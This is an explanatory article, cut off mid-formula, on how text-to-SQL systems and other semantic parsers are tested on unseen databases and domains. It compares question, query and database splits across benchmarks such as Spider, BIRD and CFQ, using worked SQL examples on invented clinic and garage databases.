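# Testing text-to-SQL systems and other semantic parsers on databases and domains they have not seen

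## What text-to-SQL systems do and how their tests are divided

Text-to-SQL means turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language that most relational databases accept. It is a branch of semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into a formal language that a computer can execute. Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, trace work on text-to-SQL back to the 1970s. Its main purpose is still to let people who know no SQL get answers from a database.

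A relational database is a set of linked tables. Its schema specifies the tables, their columns, the type of data in each column, and the keys that link the tables. Two organisations rarely have the same schema, even in the same business, so people who install a text-to-SQL system will usually run it on a schema that was not in its training data. A published accuracy figure helps them only if the test also used unfamiliar schemas. In many tests, the training data already covered the test database, and in some it also contained the test queries.

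### One question, step by step

An invented veterinary clinic will do as an example. It keeps three tables:

```
owner (owner_id, name, town)
pet   (pet_id, owner_id, name, kind)
visit (visit_id, pet_id, day, fee)
```

The column `owner_id` in `pet` is a foreign key: it repeats an identifier from `owner` and so records whose animal this is. In the same way `pet_id` ties each visit to an animal. Suppose the receptionist asks, "Which owners in Leeds have spent more than 500 in total on their dogs?" A benchmark would pair that question with a gold query, the one its authors recorded as the correct answer:

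```sql
SELECT owner.name
FROM owner
JOIN pet ON pet.owner_id = owner.owner_id
JOIN visit ON visit.pet_id = pet.pet_id
WHERE owner.town = 'Leeds' AND pet.kind = 'dog'
GROUP BY owner.owner_id
HAVING SUM(visit.fee) > 500
```

The query joins each visit to its animal and each animal to its owner, keeps only the rows that match both Leeds and dogs, adds up each owner's fees, and returns the names of owners whose total exceeds 500.

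To write this query, a system must first work out which tables and columns the words refer to, a step known as schema linking. It must link "spent" to `visit.fee` and "dogs" to `pet.kind`, although neither column name occurs in the question. It must also join the tables along a valid path, which has to run through `pet` because `owner` and `visit` share no column. Finally, it must choose the right operations. "In total" calls for a sum over each owner's visits, and a query that compared each fee with 500 would run without an error but return the wrong people.

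A system also has to write values the way the database does. "Leeds" can go into the query unchanged, but "dogs" has to become `dog`, because that is how the clinic spells it. Values in other databases are much harder to guess. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark called BIRD in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*. By their count, 70.1% of its questions depend on knowing how the database writes its values. In its basketball database, for example, the code for a centre is `C` in a column called `pos`. BIRD therefore supplies this knowledge along with the question. When Li and colleagues withheld it, GPT-4's accuracy on the test set fell from 54.89% to 34.88%. Human accuracy fell by about as much, from 92.96% to 72.37%, so most of GPT-4's loss seems to come from missing information rather than a weakness of the model. Model scores have since risen, and *Reimagining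 Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives 81.67% as the strongest published result on BIRD's test set.

Finally, the system must choose what to return. The receptionist asked "which owners", and the gold query returns names, but identifiers or names with the sums beside them would also answer the question.

### Giving the schema to a language model

Systems built for a single database did not need the schema as an input. *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the benchmark of that name, notes that most earlier work trained models without it because the tables were the same in training and testing. Such a model stores the names of tables and columns in its parameters and cannot answer questions about any other database. The model in *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) instead received the column names with every question. It built its query from those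 names, the words of the question and a small vocabulary of SQL keywords.

Language models take the same approach further. Lin, Socher and Xiong (2020), in *Bridging Textual and Tabular Data for Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing*, wrote out the question and then every table name followed by its columns, with one kind of marker before a table and another before a column. Their system, BRIDGE, also searched the question for strings that resemble values in the database, and wrote each match directly after its column. For the clinic the result would look roughly like this:

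```
Which owners in Leeds have spent more than 500 in total on their dogs?
| owner: owner_id, name, town = Leeds
| pet: pet_id, owner_id, name, kind = dog
| visit: visit_id, pet_id, day, fee
```

Adding `= dog` completes much of the schema linking. More recent formats give the model more information about the database. M-Schema, which *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes, adds the type of each column, example values and the foreign keys.

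All this works as long as the schema fits into the prompt. In *Spider 2.0*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected company-style databases with an average of 743.5 columns. One cause of error they list is prompts that exceeded the model's length limit and were cut off. They also had to skip matching the question against stored values for databases on Google's BigQuery service, because searching terabytes of cloud data for every question cost too much.

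The two basic ways to get a language model to write the query are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model on thousands of questions with their gold queries, adjusting its parameters so that each token of the gold query becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Prompting leaves the parameters fixed and changes only the input text, as Su, Peng and colleagues (2026) set out formally in *Agentic-SQL Revisited*. That text may contain only the instructions, schema and question, or it may also include a few worked examples, which are other questions with their correct queries. If the worked examples come from the clinic's own database, the test is in-domain, even though no parameter has changed.

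Whether fine-tuning or prompting does better has depended on the models and the prompts. In 2023 Li and colleagues fine-tuned T5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on BIRD's training set. It scored 24.05% on the test set, less than half of GPT-4's score without that training. Su and colleagues found the opposite order on Spider in 2026. Their fine-tuned models of eight billion parameters got between 76.0% and 82.2% of the test questions right, against 51.5% for DeepSeek V3 and 66.3% for GLM-4 with three worked examples each. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the method, since the models differ as well. The prompt also seems to matter a great deal. Su and colleagues list a published score of 85.3% on Spider for the older GPT-4 with DIN-SQL, a method that breaks the task into several prompts.

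Two further developments make the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar databases less clear. The first is agentic systems, in which the model can inspect the schema, run trial queries and correct its answer before submitting it. A trial query can show, for example, that the clinic writes `dog` and not `canine`. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the training signal comes from executing the query. Zhong and colleagues did this in 2017 with a reward of +1 for a correct result, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for an invalid query. Dave and colleagues report that since 2025 many of the strongest systems have relied on large language models trained in this general way.

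### What a system cannot take along to another database

A second invented database, for a car repair garage, holds the same sort of facts in a different shape:

```
client (client_no, surname, city)
job    (job_no, client_no, make, bill)
```

"Which clients in Leeds have spent more than 500 in total on their Fords?" is nearly the receptionist's question again. Its gold query differs in every name and has one join fewer:

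```sql
SELECT client.surname
FROM client
JOIN job ON job.client_no = client.client_no
WHERE client.city = 'Leeds' AND job.make = 'Ford'
GROUP BY client.client_no
HAVING SUM(job.bill) > 500
```

Lin and colleagues give such a pair from Spider, in which two counting questions with similar intent have queries that look very different because the schemas differ.

A system trained on plenty of examples from the clinic could have learned the whole query as a query template, with blanks where "Leeds", "dog" and "500" stand. It would then only need to match the question to the template and fill in the blanks. Yu and colleagues describe how the older datasets encouraged this by pairing each query with some four to ten phrasings of the same question, so that test queries had usually appeared in training. The template is useless at the garage because the garage's database has none of the tables it uses.

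Smaller pieces of knowledge don't transfer between databases either. In the clinic database, "spent" means `visit.fee`, and a person is linked to a payment through `pet`. In the garage database, "spent" means `job.bill`, and the link is direct. A capable system can work out both from the garage's schema, but it can't rely on memory as it could for the clinic. General knowledge does transfer, for example that "in total" calls for `SUM` and that a condition on a sum belongs in the `HAVING` clause.

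Datasets also differ in their conventions. Suppose the clinic's gold queries always returned names and the garage's always returned client numbers. A model could not infer this from the question or the schema. Yu and colleagues remark that with one database, the examples are enough to teach a model which columns are the default, but defaults differ between domains and between people. They therefore required Spider's annotators to say in each question what to return. A system that misses an unstated convention on a new database has not failed to generalise in any useful sense, since a careful human newcomer would miss it too. Deng, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*, still count conventions and domain knowledge among the reasons to keep testing on the old single-database datasets, because these come from real applications, where both are common.

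### Dividing the questions into training and test

Suppose a benchmark contains many questions about the clinic and many about the garage, and the training set includes the receptionist's question about dogs in Leeds. Which other questions may appear in the test set?

| Possible test question | Question split | Query split | Database split, clinic in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which owners in York have spent more than 200 in total on their cats?" (clinic, same template) | yes | no | no |
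| "How many dogs live in York?" (clinic, new template) | yes | yes | no |
| "Which clients in Leeds have spent more than 500 in total on their Fords?" (garage) | yes | yes | yes |

A question split divides the questions at random between training and test sets, requiring only that no question-query pair appear in both. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues observe that the task then comes close to classification, in which the system picks a query template and fills in its blanks. In *Advising*, their dataset of students' questions about courses, 4,570 questions share 211 templates, about 22 to each, so few test questions will have a template that is missing from the training set. They do not dismiss the question split, because it measures how well a system handles new wordings, which is all the system needs to do if the dataset covers everything users will ever ask about one database.

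Users do tend to combine questions, though. Someone who has asked which courses a professor teaches and which courses meet on Fridays may next ask which of that professor's courses meet on Fridays. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues proposed the query split to test whether systems can handle such new combinations. They replace the specific values in every query with variables, treat queries that have become identical as one template, and randomly assign each template, with all its questions, to training, development or test. (Researchers use the development set to compare versions of a system before the final test.) The test queries are then new, but they use the same database, so a system can still learn the meaning of "spent", the path through `pet` and the clinic's conventions from the other templates.

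A database split removes that by putting all questions about a database in either training or the test. Yu and colleagues divided Spider both by question and by database, and every system they tried did much worse under the database split. However, a database split does not prevent query outlines seen in training from appearing in the test. The query about Fords has almost the same outline as the one about dogs once the names of tables and columns are removed as well.

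A database split also leaves in place the conventions that all the databases in a benchmark share. Spider's annotators agreed on a single form wherever several equivalent queries were possible, and they spelled out abbreviated column names, so that `stu_id` became "student id". A model trained on 146 of Spider's databases can learn these conventions and score higher on the remaining ones as a result. Only a cross-benchmark test, with training on one benchmark and testing on another by different authors, removes that advantage.

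### How a prediction counts as correct

Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the predicted query returns the same result as the gold query. If Vₙ is the result of the gold query for question n, V̂ₙ the result of the predicted query, and N the number of questions, then

execution accuracy = (number of questions with V̂ₙ = Vₙ) / N.

Exact set match compares the queries rather than their results. The scorer splits both queries into clauses, treats each clause's contents as an unordered set, and accepts the prediction only if every set matches. The conditions on the town and the kind of animal can therefore come in either order. The exact string comparison that Zhong and colleagues reported alongside execution accuracy would have rejected the reversed order. As Yu and colleagues defined it for Spider, exact set match ignores specific values, so `'York'` in place of `'Leeds'`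 would still pass.

Comparing query results can accept a wrong query that returns the right rows by luck, while comparing query structure can reject a correct query that is written differently from the gold query. Spider 2.0 uses a looser comparison of results that ignores extra columns, because its questions do not always say which columns to return.

### The main benchmarks

Most published results are on four benchmarks. The figures below come from each benchmark's own paper, except the column counts, which Lei and colleagues compiled from the test data.

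| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Databases | Tables per database | Columns per database | Separation of training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 2017 | 80,654 | 24,241 single tables | 1 | 6.3 | each table in one part only |
| Spider | 2018 | 10,181, plus 1,659 from six older datasets | 206 | 5.1 | 27.1 | database split: 146 training, 20 development, 40 test |
| BIRD | 2023 | 12,751 | 95 | 7.3 | 54.2 | database split: 69 training, 11 development, 15 hidden test |
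| Spider 2.0 | 2024 | 632 | 213 | more than in the other three | 743.5 | no training set |

Many papers report BIRD results on the development set, which has 11 databases and 1,534 questions, a count *SQLBench* (2024) also gives. According to the *Spider 2.0* page of XLANG Lab, which maintains that benchmark, a setting of 68 tasks involving whole code projects replaced the original setting of 632 tasks in May 2025. Two other sets, Snow and Lite, each have 547 ordinary text-to-SQL questions. XLANG Lab advises against fine-tuning on the gold queries it has released. For systems whose developers follow this advice, Spider 2.0 is in effect a cross-benchmark test, because their SQL training data comes from other sources.

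WikiSQL was the first large dataset to test on tables outside the training set. Zhong and colleagues generated random queries from Wikipedia tables, used templates to turn each into a stilted question, and paid crowd workers to rephrase the questions and check one another's versions. The queries had to be simple for this to work. Each selects one column from one table, sometimes with a count or a maximum, under conditions on other columns. The queries have no joins or grouping, so neither the receptionist's question nor the garage's could occur. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found that more than half of the dataset follows a single pattern, which selects one column under one equality condition.

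The test tables are also less new than they appear, because many Wikipedia pages carry tables with identical columns, such as the match records of different football teams. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-shot Text-to-SQL Learning with Auxiliary Task*, compared column names between the training and test tables and found that only 5,201 of the 15,878 test questions concern a schema absent from training. On those questions, the system they examined, a strong one at the time, lost accuracy mainly in the `WHERE` clause, where the model must match words to columns and copy values.

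In *SQLNet* (2017), Xu, Liu and Song reshuffled WikiSQL so that every table appeared at least once in training. Their system's execution accuracy was 70.3% on the reshuffled test set and 68.0% on the original. This 2.3-point gap is weak evidence that unseen tables hardly matter, because two thirds of the original test questions already had familiar columns and a single table has no join paths to learn. By 2020 BRIDGE had reached 91.9% on WikiSQL's test set. Su and colleagues now keep the dataset only as a historical reference because they consider single tables no longer an adequate test for current systems.

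## The same benchmark divided by question, by query and by database

Researchers can see what a split measures by keeping the dataset and system the same and changing only how the data is divided into training and test sets. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues did this with eight datasets, each about a single database, comparing a question split with a query split. Some systems that did well under the question split produced almost no correct queries under the query split.

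### Eight datasets under two splits

Five of the datasets came from researchers in language processing: *Advising*, ATIS (flight bookings), GeoQuery (US geography), Restaurants and Scholar (academic publications). The other three (Academic, IMDB and Yelp) came from database researchers and have fewer than 200 questions each.

A query split needs a rule for when two queries count as the same. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues first rewrote all the SQL in one style, with columns, tables and conditions in alphabetical order. They then marked the words in each question that supply values to its query, so that they could replace those values with blanks. Finally, they searched three of the datasets by hand for equivalent questions with different SQL. ATIS alone had 141 sets of such duplicates, covering 380 queries. Without this step, a test query could have differed from a training query only in how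 it was written.

They also built a baseline that can only reuse training queries. It stores every query template in the training set. A recurrent network reads the question in both directions and labels each word as either unused or the filler for a particular blank, such as the first city. A second, small network picks a stored template, and the labelled words fill its blanks. The baseline fails whenever the right template is missing from the training set, so its score under a query split is 0 by construction.

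The copying model, one of the systems they compared with it, can in principle write any query. It produces SQL one token at a time. At each step it weights each word of the question by relevance, then either writes a token from its vocabulary or copies the word with the greatest weight.

The table gives accuracy in percent, measured by comparing the predicted SQL with the gold query. The third column is the score the baseline would get if it always chose the right template and filled every blank correctly. This is effectively the share of test questions whose template is in the training set under the question split.

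| Dataset | Questions per template | Template seen in training | Baseline, question split | Copying model, question split | Copying model, query split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 100 | 80 | 70 | 0 |
| ATIS | 5.6 | 69 | 46 | 51 | 32 |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 78 | 57 | 71 | 20 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 4 |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 84 | 52 | 59 | 5 |
| Academic | 1.1 | 11 | 0 | 81 | 74 |
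| IMDB | 1.5 | 47 | 0 | 26 | 9 |
| Yelp | 1.2 | 25 | 1 | 12 | 4 |

A high score under the question split is not evidence that a system can compose queries, because on Advising a program that cannot compose them outscored every other system in the comparison.

Under the query split of Advising, 675 of the copying model's 705 answers were wrong but matched another query in the dataset except for the values. The model had learned to choose among known queries, much like the baseline, although nothing in its design forced it to. On ATIS, by contrast, 111 of its 347 answers were correct, 68 reproduced another template, and 162 were wrong queries that matched no template in the dataset. Some of those 162 had only trivial errors, such as an extra comma, but others combined pieces of known queries, which a model must do to succeed on a query split.

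Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also tested systems with all values, such as names and numbers, replaced by placeholders, so that the systems no longer had to find them. A version of the model without copying then scored 88% on Advising under the question split and still 0% under the query split, so trouble with values does not explain the drop.

### The headline score as a mixture

Under a question split, some test questions have a template that the system saw in training and others do not. If s is the share with a seen template, a the accuracy on those questions and b the accuracy on the rest, then

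headline accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose that 80% of the test questions use query templates seen in training, and that a system answers 90% of these correctly but only 20% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. A buyer might therefore expect it to get about three in four new kinds of query right, when it gets only one in five. Overall accuracy also depends on how repetitive the dataset is. If 95% of the questions used templates seen in training, the same system would score 86.5%.

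If the copying model's query-split score is close to b, the formula and the table's figures give a rough estimate of the model's a. On GeoQuery, 71 = 0.78 × a + 0.22 × 20, so a is about 85%. The same calculation gives about 60% for ATIS and 69% for Scholar. On Advising, s is 100%, so b drops out of the formula, and the question split could not have revealed that the model was unable to handle new templates.

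### Why Academic and the logical forms behaved differently

On Academic, the copying model's accuracy fell only from 81% on the question split to 74% on the query split. One reason is that the dataset has hardly more questions than templates, so the two splits divide it almost identically. Even under the question split, only 11% of test questions had a template seen in training. If the model got all of those right, it must still have answered about 79% of the others correctly to reach 81%.

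Low repetition explains why the two scores on Academic are close, but not why both are high. IMDB and Yelp repeat their templates almost as rarely, yet the model scored 9% and 4% on them under the query split. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues tried a query split with only one question per template on four of the more repetitive datasets, accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suspect that the wording made Academic easy. Its makers listed the queries that a search page could express and wrote a sentence for each. Every question starts with "return me", names the field wanted and then adds any conditions, so each part of the sentence corresponds to a part of the query. A model that has learned the parts can assemble new combinations, but real users are unlikely to word their questions so regularly.

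The split also had little effect when Finegan-Dollak and colleagues retrained an existing parser on versions of ATIS and GeoQuery that use logical forms, an older notation for the meaning of a question, instead of SQL. Logical forms follow the wording of a question more closely than SQL does. For example, "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" share one SQL query but have two logical forms. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues think this closeness encourages a model to learn how the parts combine. It also weakens the split, because two paraphrases can count as different queries and end up on opposite sides.

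### Spider divided by question and by database

The eight datasets have one database each, so they cannot show how a system performs on a new schema. Yu and colleagues could test this with Spider's 206 databases. For the question split, they randomly divided the 11,840 questions into 8,659 for training, 1,034 for development and 2,147 for the test. Under both splits, every system received the column names of the database it was querying and could choose only among those, even if the database was not in its training data.

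The two best systems, SQLNet and TypeSQL, fill the slots of a predefined query outline. TypeSQL also labels words in the question with types, using column names and the contents of the database. The table gives both systems' test scores. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that the system found.

| Score | TypeSQL, question split | TypeSQL, database split | SQLNet, question split | SQLNet, database split |
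|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set match | 33.0 | 8.2 | 18.3 | 12.4 |
| F1 on `SELECT` | 77.3 | 36.4 | 59.8 | 44.5 |
| F1 on `WHERE` | 52.4 | 16.0 | 32.9 | 19.8 |
| F1 on `GROUP BY` | 47.0 | 17.2 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| F1 on `ORDER BY` | 67.5 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 48.8 |
| F1 on SQL keywords | 78.4 | 66.2 | 76.1 | 64.0 |

TypeSQL lost three quarters of its accuracy and SQLNet about a third, which reversed their ranking. A developer who chose between them using the question split would have picked the worse one for new databases.

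The scores for each clause show that most of the loss came from choosing columns. TypeSQL lost 41 points on `SELECT`, where it has to name the right columns, but only 12 on the keyword score, which covers words such as `GROUP BY` and `COUNT` and ignores column names. On a new database it still scored slightly higher than SQLNet on keywords, so it had kept most of its ability to choose the operations. Yu and colleagues also concluded that TypeSQL handles complex SQL but fails to generalise to new databases.

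These are revised figures. In their original abstract, Yu and colleagues reported a best score of 9.7% under the database split, not 12.4%. According to the dataset's changelog, they changed the scoring script in October 2018 and updated all the baseline results.

### What a comparison of splits cannot separate

Changing the split also changes the test questions, and some databases are harder than others. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the number of foreign keys rises. If the 40 test databases happened to be harder than average, scores under the database split would drop even for a system that generalised perfectly.

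A database split also makes both the schemas and the queries in the test set new, because a query about the garage cannot occur in training if the garage's tables are absent. Spider's question split often leaves the exact test query in the training set, because its 10,181 original questions share 5,693 queries. TypeSQL's 24.8-point loss therefore includes the points it would lose on new queries to a known database, which Yu and colleagues did not measure separately.

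Wang, Lapata and Titov (2020), in *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, repeated the comparison with a stronger parser. When they trained on 80% of the questions about each Spider database and tested on the remaining 20%, the parser scored 78.2% on exact set match. Under the usual database split it scored 56.4%, despite having more training examples. They call the comparison only a proxy for the effect of a new domain, because the test sets differ, but a 22-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

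Two later experiments included all three splits. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) fine-tuned T5, Google's pretrained language model, on Spider. Its question and query splits used 51 databases with more than 50 questions each. In *CSS* (2023), Zhang, Li and colleagues built a Chinese dataset about medical records and tested RAT-SQL, a parser designed for unfamiliar schemas. The scores below are exact set match or a close equivalent, ignoring values.

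| System and dataset | Question split | Query split | Database split |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base (220 million parameters), Spider | 82.0 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| T5-3B (3 billion parameters), Spider | 85.6 | 64.8 | 70.0 |
| RAT-SQL, CSS | 89.0 | 58.9 | 43.4 |

In all three rows, scores fall by more than 20 points on new templates even when the database is familiar, so the unfamiliar schema does not account for the whole gap between a question split and a database split.

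Whether a new database is harder than a new template varies from row to row. T5-3B did better on new databases, but the comparison favours them. For the database split, the model trained on Spider's standard training set, which is more than twice as large as the query split's 3,280 examples. Templates from training, such as counting the rows of a table, can also recur under a database split.

The new databases in CSS were much harder, although they were closely related to the old ones. Zhang and colleagues started with two databases and derived 19 more by merging tables, splitting them or inserting a linking table between them. In one example, RAT-SQL left a new linking table out of its query. The column names probably added to the difficulty, because many of them, unlike Spider's, are codes that no question would contain. The score on new databases is also uncertain, because a fifth of the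 21 databases is only about four. RAT-SQL scored 36.6% on the development databases and 43.4% on the test databases.

The T5 experiment also tested T5-Base with the name of the database but not its schema. Under the question split, it scored 76.5%, only 5.5 points less than with the schema. The model had evidently memorised most of the tables and columns it needed from the training queries. Under the query split, leaving out the schema lowered the score by 14 points. Even with many databases, a question split can therefore give a good score to a system that would fail on any new database.

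### How the score on new databases rose from 12% to 91%

Yale's *Spider 1.0* leaderboard records progress under the database split. Exact set match was its first metric, because early systems did not predict values and so could not produce executable queries.

| Date | System | Exact set match | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | SQLNet | 12.4 | |
| May 2019 | IRNet + BERT | 54.7 | |
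| May 2020 | RAT-SQL v3 + BERT | 65.6 | |
| May 2020 | GAZP + BERT | 53.3 | 53.5 |
| July 2021 | T5-3B + PICARD | 71.9 | 75.1 |
| February 2023 | RESDSQL-3B + NatSQL | 72.0 | 79.9 |
| April 2023 | DIN-SQL + GPT-4 | 60.0 | 85.3 |
| August 2023 | DAIL-SQL + GPT-4, with self-consistency | | 86.6 |
| November 2023 | MiniSeek | 81.5 | 91.2 |

Execution accuracy rose from 53.5% in May 2020 to 85.3% in April 2023, but the low starting point exaggerates the rise. The 53.5% came from GAZP, which was well behind RAT-SQL, the best parser at the time. RAT-SQL had no execution score because it did not predict values. When Wang and colleagues added value prediction to their own version of RAT-SQL, it reached 64.1%.

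Better schema linking accounts for much of the early progress. RAT-SQL represents the question's words, the tables and the columns as nodes in one graph and labels the relations between them, such as a column belonging to a table or a word matching a column name. The model uses these relations to determine which items are relevant to one another, then builds the query as a syntax tree that follows SQL's grammar. When Wang and colleagues removed the word matches, accuracy on the development databases fell from 55.6% to 38.2%.

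That gain may not carry over fully to real use. Wang and colleagues point out that Spider's annotators could see the schema when they wrote their questions, so they tended to reuse its words. A receptionist who has never seen the column names will use them less often.

Pretraining on large amounts of text also helped. According to Yale's figures, BERT, a pretrained model that represents each word in its context, raised IRNet from 46.7% to 54.7% and the second version of RAT-SQL from 57.2% to 61.9%. A pretrained model already loosely associates "spent" with fees and bills, whereas a parser trained only on Spider would have to learn that association from a few thousand questions.

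With larger models, specialised designs mattered less. T5 reads the question and schema as plain text and writes the query the same way, but it can produce invalid SQL. Zhang and colleagues describe PICARD as checking each step of the output and rejecting tokens that would break the grammar. On Spider's development set, T5-3B scored 70.0% without PICARD and 75.5% with it, but the second system also used the contents of the databases, so the difference cannot be attributed to PICARD alone.

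Wang and colleagues tried to improve generalisation through the training procedure itself. At each step they draw two groups of training databases with no database in common, a source group S and a target group T. From S they compute a trial update of the model's parameters θ:

θ′ = θ − α∇L_S(θ),

where L_S is the model's loss on the source group, ∇L_S its gradient and α the size of the step. They then update the model to reduce

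L_S(θ) + L_T(θ′).

The second term is the loss on the target group after the trial update. It is small only if learning from S also helped on T, so training favours updates that also help on other databases. This raised the parser's execution accuracy on the test set from 64.1% to 66.1%, a modest gain compared with those from pretraining. It also slightly improved the score on familiar databases.

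The jump past 80% came with prompted large language models. DIN-SQL scored over 5 points higher than the best fine-tuned system in execution accuracy but 12 points lower on exact set match. GPT-4 often wrote queries that returned the right result but differed in form from the gold query. Fine-tuned systems had learned the forms that Spider's annotators preferred, so part of their exact set match score had little to do with answering questions.

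The highest score on the leaderboard, 91.2%, is also the newest. Its developers are anonymous, and the entry still lists its code and paper as forthcoming, so outsiders can't tell which technique produced the score. Lei and colleagues nonetheless use it as the reference point for Spider when they report 21.3% on Spider 2.0. Among systems with a published description, XiYan-SQL has the highest score, 89.65% in November 2024, according to *Semantic Parsing on spider*, a community list of results.

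Small differences between early and late scores mean little, because Yu and colleagues corrected about 4% of the development examples in June 2020, along with errors in the test set, and changed the official measure that November. Some of the later rise in scores may also come from models that had been trained on Spider's data. Researchers still use the benchmark to test smaller models. *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings with Small LLMs via Iterative Retry Workflows* (2026), for example, uses Spider's 1,034 development questions.

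### Large language models under more than one split

No published experiment seems to have tested a current large language model on both a question split and a database split of the same benchmark. This may be partly because the distinction is harder to apply to such models. If a model receives only the schema and the question, the benchmark's training set is not used, and the splits differ only in their test questions. The splits matter again when developers fine-tune the model or include worked examples in the prompt.

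The closest study to a replication is *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025). It used PAUQ, a corrected version of Spider in which far fewer gold queries return an empty result, which a wrong query could match by luck. It compared Spider's database split with two splits in which training and test questions share databases. One was a query split, and the other put short queries in training and long ones in the test set, with every token in the test queries also occurring in training. The table gives execution accuracy.

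| System | Query split | Short to long queries | Database split |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 73.8 | 28.2 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, fully fine-tuned | 69.7 | 36.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4 with DAIL-SQL | 86.0 | 66.4 | 76.5 |

GPT-4 scored 86.0% on new templates, while the 2018 scores on Advising, Restaurants and Scholar were near zero. The benchmark and the scoring are different, but a new template on a known database is clearly less of an obstacle than it was. GPT-4 scored 9.5 points lower on new databases. DAIL-SQL, which adds relevant questions and their queries to the prompt, may explain some of this gap. Under the query split, but not the database split, these examples can come from the test database and show the model how that database's tables join. Llama 3, however, did slightly better on new databases than on new templates.

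The split by length lowered all three systems' scores, and the fine-tuned ones' most. Long queries are harder anyway, so part of the drop would remain even if the training set contained them. Yet GPT-4 was also tested on long queries and still scored 66.4%, while T5-3B fell to 28.2%. Fine-tuning on short queries seems to have taught the smaller models to write short queries. Because Somov and Tutubalina included no question split, we cannot tell from their figures how much accuracy each system lost by moving away from familiar templates.

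*EHR-SeqSQL* (2024) does include a random split, though only for questions about health records. Its other split tests models on new query structures whose parts all occur in training. All models did well on the random split. ChatGPT generalised better to new structures than the fine-tuned models when each had to answer a question in one go. Models also generally did better on new structures when the dataset broke a question into a series of simpler ones, each with its own query.

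New query structures may be rare in practice. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) collected 376 schemas and generated more than 20,000 questions with matching queries. A few hundred templates covered the vast majority of the queries, regardless of the schema's size or complexity. If real queries are similar, a broadly trained system will seldom encounter a new structure on a new database, and its main difficulty will be filling familiar structures with the right tables, columns and values. But the study generated its queries rather than collecting them from users, and people at work may ask for more unusual things.

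## Separating new vocabulary from new combinations in other semantic parsing tasks

A semantic parser can translate language into any formal representation, such as SPARQL (a query language for graph-shaped data) or a list of actions for a robot. Some semantic parsing tasks can separate the effect of new names from the effect of new query structures, which a database split mixes. Researchers change either the names or how queries combine them, and keep the other fixed.

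Much of this work uses knowledge bases, which store facts as links between entities, such as a producer and a play. Each link belongs to a relation, and each entity belongs to one or more classes. Relations and classes are the schema items of a knowledge base, much like the columns and tables of a relational database. *Beyond I.I.D.* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) reports that the curated part of Freebase, a large public knowledge base, has 6,265 relations and 2,038 classes in 86 domains. Researchers can use a single schema of this size to keep whole domains out of training, or only certain combinations of schema items.

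### New names in familiar structures

Overnight is a dataset of 13,682 questions in eight domains, including recipes, housing and calendars. In *Decoupling Structure and Lexicon for Zero-Shot Semantic Parsing*, Herzig and Berant (2018) used it to test parsers on unseen domains. They held out each domain in turn for testing and trained on the other seven.

Their method relies on questions from different domains having the same structure. "What meetings have no more than 3 attendees?" and "Which recipe needs no more than two ingredients?" differ mainly in their content words. The method replaces those words with their parts of speech, and a model trained on the other domains translates the result into a logical form with blanks. A second model aligns each blank with a word in the original question. The system then fills each blank with the schema item whose description is closest in meaning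 to that word, and rejects combinations of items if the resulting logical form does not execute.

The table gives the average share of questions answered correctly in seven domains.

| Parser | Trained on the target domain | Trained only on other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural parser | 74.8 | 0.6 |
| Parser that fills blanks | 58.5 | 53.4 |

The ordinary parser failed on new domains because the only names it could output were those in its training data. Replacing each of those names with the most similar one from the target domain raised its score to just 5.4%.

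The best score without in-domain training is 21.4 points below the best score with it, mostly because of the method. Removing the content words discards useful information, so the parser that fills blanks reached only 58.5% even with training in the target domain. Without that training, its score fell by another 5.1 points. Herzig and Berant estimate that using their method was equivalent to having about 400 annotated questions from the target domain, or 30% of its training data.

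The 5.1 points measure the loss from new names only where the structures are familiar. Herzig and Berant left out the basketball domain because 98% of its examples use a way of representing events that six of the other domains lack, and they dropped 68% of the social network examples for the same reason. Even with these exclusions, choosing the structure was harder than filling in its blanks. On the development data, the system's first choice of structure was right for 49.1% of questions. When the structure was right, the system filled in all the blanks correctly 77.0% of the time.

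### New combinations of familiar parts

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, did the reverse, keeping the parts of the questions familiar and making their combinations new. Their dataset, CFQ, pairs 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, with SPARQL queries on Freebase. They illustrate the idea with four questions, shown here with simplified queries:

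| Set | Question | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Who directed Inception? | find x where x directed Inception |
| Training | Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger? | check whether Christopher Nolan produced Goldfinger |
| Test | Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger? | check whether Christopher Nolan directed Goldfinger |
| Test | Who produced Inception? | find x where x produced Inception |

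The two training questions contain every verb, name and question form in the test, so a system that has learned what each part means should be able to answer the test questions.

A program generated all the questions and queries from 443 rules, which makes it possible to measure how new a combination is. Keysers and colleagues call a single rule an atom and a group of rules applied together a compound. If an atom or compound k has the share pₖ in training and qₖ in the test, the overlap between the two sets is

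C_α = Σₖ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α),

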